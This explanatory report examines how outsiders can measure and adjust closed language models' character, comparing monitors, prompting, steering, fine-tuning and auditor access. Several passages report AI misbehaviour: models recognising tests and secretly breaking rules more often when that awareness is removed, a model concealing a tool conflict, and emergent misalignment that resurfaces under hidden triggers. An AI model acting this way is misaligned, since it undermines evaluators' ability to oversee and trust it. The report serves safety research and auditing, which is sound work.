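Here p_fresh and p_drifted are the two projections, and v is the axis scaled to unit length. The strength α took the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The projection rose steadily with α, as intended, but the judge's score for assistant-like answers fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3. The correlation between projection and score was −0.80.

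This result is a reason not to treat the projection as a measure of how the model will sound to users, but it is weaker evidence that steering makes the behaviour worse. If −0.80 is a rank correlation across the four strengths, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, a third of the time. The researchers steered at only one layer and didn't check whether the answers remained fluent. Lu and colleagues had to cap eight layers in the same model, so steering at more layers might have worked. The axis and the judge may also measure different things, since a model can voice an opinion about Python while still behaving as an assistant.

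Written descriptions of activations have a related weakness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether such descriptions could help a monitor pick out the true account of an activation. When the alternatives were accounts of other activations, the true one won all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one to four false claims, it won only 56 to 64 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. The paper attributes this to the training, which rewards information that tells activations apart, whether or not the claims are true.

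Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the descriptions more accurate, partly by reading several layers and tokens together. This also improved results on auditing tasks such as catching a model that silently makes something up. But they found that training an autoencoder for too long can make it worse at some of these tasks.

### Cost, timing and kind

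For traits that show openly in answers, such as flattery or rudeness, a monitor without activations mainly costs more to run, and the extra cost is smaller for measuring a trait than for catching every instance. If 5 per cent of a model's answers are sycophantic, a judge that reads a random sample of 1,000 can estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, not counting the judge's own errors. Someone who wants to stop every sycophantic answer has to pay for the judge to read all the answers, whereas a developer could check them far more cheaply with a probe.

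Monitoring activations sometimes takes more compute than monitoring text. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer takes about half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A judge could score the same transcript after reading it once.

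Without activations, a monitor may detect a problem later, which matters most when it has to act before the model finishes writing. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In five such transcripts, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote any of it. A developer could in principle use a signal like this to stop an answer before it starts.

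A customer can make up for some of this by holding back each answer until a judge has read it, though this adds a delay. With an agent, the customer's software can often check each action before carrying it out. Activations don't always reveal a problem early either. In one test, a calculation tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer.

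A monitor that reads only text cannot distinguish between quite different internal states when the text is compatible with both. The best-documented example is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that the autoencoder found signs of this suspicion in Opus 4.6 on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. In a test of destructive actions, the autoencoder found such signs 16 per cent of the time, although the model never mentioned any suspicion.

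Nobody can check these figures against what the model "believed", but they moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model or made the tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that asking the model afterwards might also work. They prefer activations because a direct question encourages the model to look for clues it had not noticed before, and because the model might not answer honestly.

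When checking for sycophancy, a monitor without activations can also miss one kind of information entirely. Wang, whose tool works from text, accepts that it could miss a harmless-looking prompt that pushes a model's activations towards sycophancy. If a model praises a weak essay, a judge can tell that the praise is undeserved, but not whether the model internally represented the essay as weak. A probe on the activations might settle that, provided it can distinguish flattery from sincere agreement.

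## How can a user change a closed model's character without access to its activations?

A customer who finds a closed model too flattering can change the text the model receives, pay for further training where the provider sells it, or filter the answers before anyone reads them. The table compares these methods with steering, which the customer can't use because it would mean subtracting a sycophancy vector from the model's activations.

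| Method | Strength | Precision | How long it lasts | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (needs activations) | Adjustable, until the answers break down | One direction, which may include related traits | As long as the software adds the vector | Less relevant and less coherent answers |
| System prompt | High for most requests | Can express detailed instructions | Later messages may override it | Few for fluency |
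| Reminder during a conversation | High on the questions tested | Low, since unrelated reminders also have an effect | At least 100 messages in one test | Also changes models that need no correction |
| Fine-tuning | High | Low, since other behaviour may change too | Until the provider retires the model | Shifts that standard tests can miss |
| Selecting among answers | Limited by what the model already writes | Depends on the judge | One answer at a time | Extra cost and delay |

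### System prompts and steering on the same model

Researchers have compared system prompts with steering on open-weight models, where they can use both. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Each method had to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary requests. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the request (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

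score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with c = 2, i = 1 and f = 2 scores 3 ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the answer scores zero, so a method can't do well by producing incoherent text that mentions the bridge.

Across 500 concepts, prompting scored 0.89 on average, and three kinds of fine-tuning averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. Steering with a difference between two averages, which is how persona vectors are computed, scored only 0.24. Prompting improved from about 0.7 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while this kind of steering stayed between 0.16 and 0.32. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following the request.

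Better steering methods have since narrowed the gap with prompting. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled sparse autoencoder features more carefully and came close, on the same benchmark, to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. But LoRA scored 0.62 in the original results, so steering would still trail prompting even if it matched LoRA.

Most of these concepts are words or topics, and character traits may respond differently. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 behaviours. The table gives a judge's average score, from 0 to 100, for how strongly the behaviour showed.

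| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did slightly better than prompting on personality traits and much worse on identities that require specific knowledge. But its coherence score was 49, compared with about 88 for prompting, and its answers were only about half as relevant. Some of this damage may have come from steering too strongly, since coherence fell steeply as the strength rose. A customer who wants a usable assistant would probably still choose prompting, even for personality traits.

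Prompting may work well because a prompt affects each token differently, whereas plain steering adds the same vector everywhere. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tests steering that imitates a prompt by varying the strength from one activation to the next. With its best version, applied at all layers, all three models tested expressed traits more strongly than they did with prompting. The simpler versions couldn't reproduce the effects of some kinds of instructions, such as rules about an answer's format. Steering can therefore bring out traits more strongly than a prompt, but the basic persona-vector method often doesn't.

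A prompt's main weakness is that later text can override it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open-weight models 11 personas through prompts, steering or fine-tuning, then told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Prompted models often reverted to sounding like a standard assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and fine-tuning held up best on average. The fine-tuned models' answers were also more coherent than the steered models' in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons. The team was testing its own fine-tuning method, so independent comparisons would be useful.

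### A reminder in the middle of a conversation

Ding and colleagues, who measured persona drift in long coding sessions, also tested a correction that a user can insert at any point. It is about 78 tokens long and consists of two user messages, each followed by a scripted reply. In one, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. In the other, the user asks for a single command without an introduction and gives an example.

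The message brought scores for assistant-like answers close to the maximum of 3 on nearly all the models tested. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect did not decline after 20 further exchanges. In the four Claude models tested, scores were 0.15 to 0.43 points higher with the message than with the reminder about identity in the system prompt.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the message describes what the judge is looking for. A model that has read that it has no preferences will decline to name a favourite programming language. Ding and colleagues also inserted placebos with the same structure but no description of the model's character. The table gives the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 across ten sessions.

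| Inserted text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: write short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: convert units | 2.00 |
| Placebo: write numbered summaries | 2.16 |
| Corrective message | 2.91 |
| The same instructions twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The corrective message raised the score by 1.37 points, and the placebos raised it by 0.36 to 0.62. Between a quarter and nearly half of the gain therefore came from interrupting the session with any structured request. The message also raised scores in models that had barely drifted. These results suggest that the message acts as a general reset combined with an instruction, rather than repairing a damaged character.

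The unit-conversion placebo restored the model's attention to format about as well as the corrective message did. In a test with strict layout rules, the model followed them 82 per cent of the time without a message, 90 per cent with the corrective message and 89 per cent with the placebo.

Activation capping, by contrast, does not change an activation when its projection is within the normal range. A customer could roughly imitate this by sending the reminder only when a judge detects drift. Nautilus Compass adds its warnings selectively in this way, but they made little measurable difference to the models' behavior.

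### Fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads example prompts with the answers they want, and the provider's software adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* presents this as a way to get a desired style and content more reliably. Lambert concludes that fine-tuning shapes character better than steering does.

Training on one kind of answer can change others because the same weights produce all of them. Suppose the second number in the two-number toy model tracks politeness, and a company trains the model on polite replies to complaints. The training could raise that number only for complaints or for every prompt. Both changes fit the examples equally well, so the examples alone don't determine whether the model also becomes more polite when answering math questions.

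Some of these wider changes are harmless. Maiya and colleagues trained models to be loving or to care about human flourishing, and most scores on five standard tests stayed within a few points of the originals. But with the loving persona, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 55 to about 47, a larger drop than their summary of "little to no effect" suggests.

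The best-known warning comes from 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on coding answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original team didn't see this effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the change. A common interpretation is that the examples fit a malicious character better than a helpful one, so training moves the model towards that character.

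*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the comparison through OpenAI's API. On a 0–100 scale, GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code but was 94 after training on secure code. GPT-4o's score fell from 93 to 68 with insecure code and rose to 96 with secure code.

Even training on secure code had a side effect. Costa and Vicente asked the models to play 100 different people and answer a moral questionnaire ten times as each one. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the rating scale rose from 19 per cent to 48 per cent after training on secure code and to 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Repeated answers as the same person also became less consistent. None of the models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge, so a customer who checked only for that would have missed these changes.

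### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Further training can suppress misalignment, but it can still return in particular contexts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers suppresses the misalignment, even when those answers come from a different field. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. The models passed the standard tests but could still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding examples.

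Training on a mix of good and bad examples had a similar result. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in the standard test. With a system prompt requiring answers written as Python text, the rate was 22 per cent.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore test it with both general questions and prompts that resemble the training examples, though these tests may still miss a trigger nobody thought of.

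### Which providers still offer it?

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that these experiments used. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only those that have recently used a fine-tuned model can start new training, and they will lose this option on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 will stop working on 23 October 2026.

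A change in the weights lasts across conversations without repeated instructions, but a customer can't keep the model or transfer the change to its successor. After January, an OpenAI customer whose fine-tuned model is retired won't be able to train a replacement on the same platform.

After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl wrote that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. This is a secondhand report, and customers would need to check which model versions each service covers.

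### Choosing among several answers

A customer can also leave the model as it is and change which answers reach the reader. The customer's software requests several answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the best one.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 40 per cent of its answers to a question. If the software requests four and the judge never makes a mistake, the reader gets flattery only when all four answers contain it:

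0.4⁴ = 0.0256

The rate falls from 40 to about 2.6 per cent, for four times the writing cost plus the cost of judging. Requesting the answers one at a time and stopping at the first good one gives the same result more cheaply. The average number of answers is then

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ = 1.624

The reader may have to wait longer, however, because the software can't request the next answer until the judge has read the last.

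The judge's mistakes limit how well this works. Suppose 40 of every 100 answers are flattering, and the judge catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the others. It accepts 8 flattering answers and 54 good ones, so about 13 per cent of the accepted answers are flattering. A more accurate judge can lower that rate, but requesting 40 answers instead of four can't bring it below that figure.

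The calculation also assumes that each new answer has an independent chance of avoiding flattery. If the model always flatters users about their poetry and never about anything else, every answer to a question about poetry will have the same fault. Selection works well only on traits that vary from one answer to the next. Steering can bring out behaviour that the model almost never shows by itself, whereas selection would need 100 attempts on average to find an answer that appears 1 per cent of the time.

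A user can send a flattering answer back to the same model, or to another one, with an instruction to remove the praise and keep the substance. This requires generating about one extra answer, and the model doing the rewriting may introduce errors or habits of its own.

### What has no equivalent through an API

Unless the developer offers steering as a service, no setting lets a customer make a model less sycophantic by a known amount. Steering lets a researcher raise or lower a trait in steps, as Jalal-Kamali did with Llama's clarifying questions. A customer can write "be a little more critical", but "a little" is not a fixed amount, and its effect may change with the next version of the model. Using a critical prompt in 30 per cent of conversations would set the average effect across them, but each conversation would still get the full effect or none.

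Changing the proportion of examples in a training set isn't a reliable way to control how strongly a model shows a trait either. Dubiński and colleagues found that increasing the share of insecure code in the training data made misaligned answers less common on some questions.

Capping has no equivalent for a closed model because it takes effect before the model chooses each token. A customer can monitor an answer and stop it when a judge flags it, but by then the model has already written the flagged words. The customer also can't make the smallest correction that would have prevented them.

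A customer also can't add a trait's vector during training, as a developer can. The nearest substitute is inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt instead of a vector to keep the model from acquiring the trait. In a simple case from *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the training answers are in a foreign language and entirely in capital letters. To teach the language without the capitals, the researchers add "You always capitalize your responses" to the training examples. Because this instruction already leads the model to write in capitals, training is less likely to make them a general habit.

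Inoculation often works, but *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) acknowledges that models may still learn to show the trait when something in the prompt triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could do this, including some with the opposite meaning. Training the model on its own answers reduced the problem without removing it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that similarity between activations predicts the trait's return. An API customer can't measure that similarity, so they have to look for triggers by trial and error.

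## Can a developer open its model's activations without releasing the weights?

A developer can let outsiders read or change a model's activations while the weights stay on its own servers. NDIF already does this for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model could offer the same service or a narrower one, such as letting people change activations without reading them, or showing them only a summary of the activations. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* treats inspecting a model's internals as a separate kind of access from sampling its text or fine-tuning it, and a developer can grant one without the others.

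### Steering as a service

In 2024, Anthropic invited developers to apply for its Beta Steering API, an experimental service for adjusting some of Claude's internal features. With such a service, the customer chooses a feature and how strongly to adjust it, and the company's software makes the adjustment, so the customer doesn't need to see the feature's direction or the model's activations.

Anthropic's sign-up form offered access to a subset of Claude's features, with documentation and example code. Testers could not use the API in products for customers or to get around Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could monitor their use and withdraw access at any time, for any reason. These terms were reasonable for an experiment, but they prevented a company from using the API to build a product such as a less flattering assistant. Anthropic doesn't appear to have turned the API into a regular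 service.

Side effects are one difficulty with selling steering. In October 2024, Anthropic reported tests on Claude 3 Sonnet that adjusted 29 features related to social bias. Moderate steering changed the model's bias scores without much loss of general ability, while stronger steering reduced it more. Some features also affected biases that their labels didn't mention. For example, a feature for awareness of gender bias also changed the scores for age bias. A customer couldn't have predicted that from the labels, so a steering service would need to publish each feature's measured effects as well as its name.

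Goodfire, an interpretability company, has offered something similar through its platform, Ember, which SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes as giving direct, programmable access to a model's internals. According to Goodfire's *Our approach to safety*, the company removed features associated with dangerous content and malicious behaviour from its API, and let safety researchers apply to study them. The developer of a closed model could remove the same kinds of features, which would meet part of the security objection to steering. But Goodfire can open only models whose weights it has, so Ember doesn't help a customer of Claude or GPT unless the model's developer takes part.

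A customer also learns little about a model's character from steering alone. If turning down a flattery feature makes the answers blunter, the customer has learned that the feature affects flattery, but not how active it was beforehand.

### The case for giving auditors more than text

Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument for deeper access in 2024. A model accepts too many inputs to test them all, so an auditor who sees only text has to guess which questions matter. The auditor also can't tell the model's behavior from the effects of the software around it. If a filter blocks rude answers before they reach the user, the model will seem more polite than it is. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues add that asking a language model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because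 its explanations tend not to match its reasoning.

In one of their examples of sycophancy, an auditor suspects that a model panders to users' politics. The auditor can look for pandering in a sample of answers, but finding none is weak evidence that it never happens. With access to activations, the auditor could train a classifier on them to tell whether the user had revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently.

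The logic is sound, but the test would seldom give such a reassuring result. A model that can follow a conversation about politics has to represent what the user said, so a classifier will usually find that representation. This shows only that the model could pander, so the auditor would still have to check whether it does, by reading its answers or by changing the activations and seeing what happens.

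There is also a case for relying on text. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it shows how the system would behave in practice and the same test works on any kind of model. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, and later experiments suggest that this depends on the case. In the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, better ways of questioning a model helped more in uncovering planted traits than tools that used activations. But in Anthropic's auditing game, descriptions of activations helped agents find a motive that they hardly ever found through conversation.

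Models that recognise tests are the most pressing reason for deeper access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. Deleting the model's reasoning about being tested raised the rate at which it secretly broke rules from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An ordinary API customer can't edit a model's reasoning like this. Reading the reasoning isn't always enough either, because a model can recognise a test without saying so, as Claude Mythos Preview did.

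Apollo Research therefore asks that outside evaluators receive activations by default wherever a model might be hiding its abilities or its suspicion that it is being tested. If the developer itself uses a version of the model that can be steered away from test awareness, Apollo asks that evaluators get that too. Apollo carries out such evaluations and would benefit from wider access, but its argument seems sound. If a developer needed activations to trust its own results, an outsider checking those results probably needs them too.

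### Keeping the weights safe

Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. The technical one, which they call "de facto white-box" access, lets auditors run any analysis on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying its weights. In one variant, auditors get full access to a mock model, write and debug their analysis on it, and then submit the finished program to run on the real one. An auditor could prepare the whole persona-vector recipe this way without having the closed model's weights.

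Such an interface has to control its outputs as well as its inputs. Suppose one connection multiplies an incoming activation of 2 by a weight of 0.3, giving 0.6. An auditor who can see both the 2 and the 0.6 can divide 0.6 by 2 to recover the weight. Casper and colleagues warn that sharing products of this kind might let someone rebuild the model. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make an interface flexible, complete and secure at once.

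As a physical safeguard, auditors can work on the model directly in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar at nuclear sites, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Legal safeguards include confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire from one another.

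Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which was supported by Google. The risks they list include theft of the model, tampering with it, accidental leaks, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation ends. They rate each risk separately for each kind of access, which is more useful than a single judgement about whether outsiders are safe. For instance, a test that only reads projections carries little risk of tampering or theft.

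Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the same fact can be commercially valuable and relevant to safety. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express, which carried the report.

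*Position* (2025) argues that an effective evaluation has to protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's, and that current methods do little to protect the evaluator's. If an auditor runs a set of sycophancy questions on the developer's server, the developer may be able to read them and train the next model to pass.

Charnock and colleagues think two tools, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, could eventually let developers give more access to a model without exposing the model itself. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. The researchers think both tools would probably have to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them for very large calculations.

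### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators of closed models worked mostly with text. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to let it test internal models and read the models' reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report (METR, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to go further and bring independent evaluators in-house. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

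Anthropic announced its first arrangement of this kind in October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

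The reports don't mention activations, and the exclusion of architecture makes it unclear whether METR can see them. The full residual stream would reveal parts of the architecture, including the number of layers and the length of each list of activations. Anthropic could avoid revealing these by giving METR projections or the output of its own interpretability tools. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview relied on such tools, so staff with the same access as its risk teams may well see some readings.

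OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms. The table compares them with Anthropic's arrangement with METR. At OpenAI, METR will examine reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results.

| Evaluator and company | Main subject | Do the reported terms mention activations? |
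|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the tests that OpenAI runs after training | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | Yes, as "model internals" |

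Goodfire, the only evaluator with confirmed access to activations, will use its own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that this access includes internal signals recorded during training. But Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models, and has promised the public only some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had also discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

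Apollo had asked for activations in May. Its agreement with OpenAI covers code, training data, reasoning traces and the right to question intermediate versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The article doesn't mention activations, but it is a short summary and may have left them out. OpenAI can withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property, or for technical reasons, but not simply because the information is unfavourable. It can also limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support its conclusions.

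Several researchers say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, for example, and Apollo has to go through OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with employees not on an approved list. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. For the study of character, internal messages matter less than access to activations and the right to publish findings from them. Only Goodfire clearly has access to activations, and it has promised to publish only part of its findings.

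### What governments can demand

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a model and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. "Other technical means" seems broad enough to include activations, though the article doesn't mention them. The Commission can use outside experts, but the evaluation has to concern a provider's legal duties or a risk to the EU as a whole, so it can't open a model to any researcher curious about its personality.

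A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail. As Apollo describes it, the code expects a developer's in-house evaluators to have activations where appropriate. For outside evaluators, it calls for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues say it never defines in practical terms. The code does allow for three standards, and they propose a level of access to match each one:

| Standard in the code | Access proposed by Charnock and colleagues |
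|---|---|
| Best practice | Text only, with minimal information about the model |
| State of the art | A partial view of the internals, with substantial information |
| More innovative processes | Weights, activations and fine-tuning, with comprehensive information |

On this reading, a developer could satisfy the lowest standard without showing anyone its model's activations. Apollo wants official guidelines to make activations part of the state of the art. Until the Commission issues guidance, a company that prefers to share less can cite whichever interpretation suits it.

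The Commission negotiated access to one closed model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, before its powers took effect. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the two reached an agreement by 1 June, but doesn't specify what kind of access the Commission obtained.

In the United States, access depends on what companies volunteer. An executive order of June 2026 invites them to submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish the rules for these reviews, so the public can't tell whether they involve activations. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September encourages each of them to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator".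 *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, noted that it was still unclear how much access these auditors would have. An auditor with access only to text could apparently meet the accord's terms.

### Real conversations without activations

Anthropic has also tried opening records of how people use Claude. In a pilot, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR ran analyses on about 250,000 conversations each. These records can show how often Claude flatters people in ordinary use, largely without the problem of models behaving well because they recognise a test.

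This is usage data, however, and has the same limits as any other text. Anthropic could add a projection for each answer by running the saved conversations through the model again, without having to release the weights or the full activations.

### Publishing trait readings

A developer could also publish such readings. It might report the average sycophancy projection for each new model, or attach a score to each answer a customer receives. Averages would be safer because they would give an attacker less information.

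The readings would reveal little about the model's internals. In a toy model with a stream of two numbers, projections onto (1, 0) and (0, 1) reveal the whole activation. But Llama-3.1-8B's stream has 4,096 numbers, so readings for all 53 traits that Zeng and colleagues studied would supply at most 53 of the 4,096 independent numbers needed to reconstruct each activation, or about 1.3 per cent. An outsider who didn't have the persona vectors would learn even less.

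To interpret a reading, an outsider would need to know the developer's description of the trait, the questions, the judge's rubric, the layer and how the developer averaged over tokens. Other researchers could then try the same method on open-weight models and see whether it measures the trait it is named for.

The reading also needs a scale. If the projection is 7, and ordinary answers average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the reading becomes

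(7 − 3) ÷ 2 = 2

or two standard deviations above normal. This works within one model, but comparing two versions is harder because the developer has to extract a new vector for each. Suppose the typical activation is (2, −1) in both versions. With the old vector (0, 1), the reading is −1. If the new vector comes out as (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, the reading is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The published score has risen by 1.4 although the activation hasn't changed. A developer that wanted to show progress between versions would therefore have to publish behavioural scores alongside the projections.

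Outsiders could check part of this if the developer let them choose the questions. They would send in their own prompts, receive the answers and the readings, and score the answers separately. If the sycophancy reading didn't rise with sycophantic answers, the vector would probably be measuring something else. Some disagreements would be informative, though, because activations are most useful where the text looks innocent. To tell these from disagreements caused by a bad vector, the outsiders would need steering results, including a comparison with random vectors.

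This check can't prove that the readings come from activations at all. A dishonest developer could have a judge model read each answer and invent a plausible score, and the scores would follow the text very well. Someone with inside access has to recompute a sample. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of its readings, an auditor who recomputed 60 chosen at random would catch at least one false reading about 95 per cent of the time:

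1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The developer should commit to a vector and a model before it sees the questions. It can do this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. An auditor can then check the files against the hashes without making the files public. A zero-knowledge proof might one day replace the auditor in this check.

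An audit can reassure people only if the auditor is independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, Anthropic's first choice, already had a joint business group with Anthropic.

An auditor would also need the training records, to check whether the developer had trained the model to lower its readings. Such training might improve the published figure without making the model flatter people any less.
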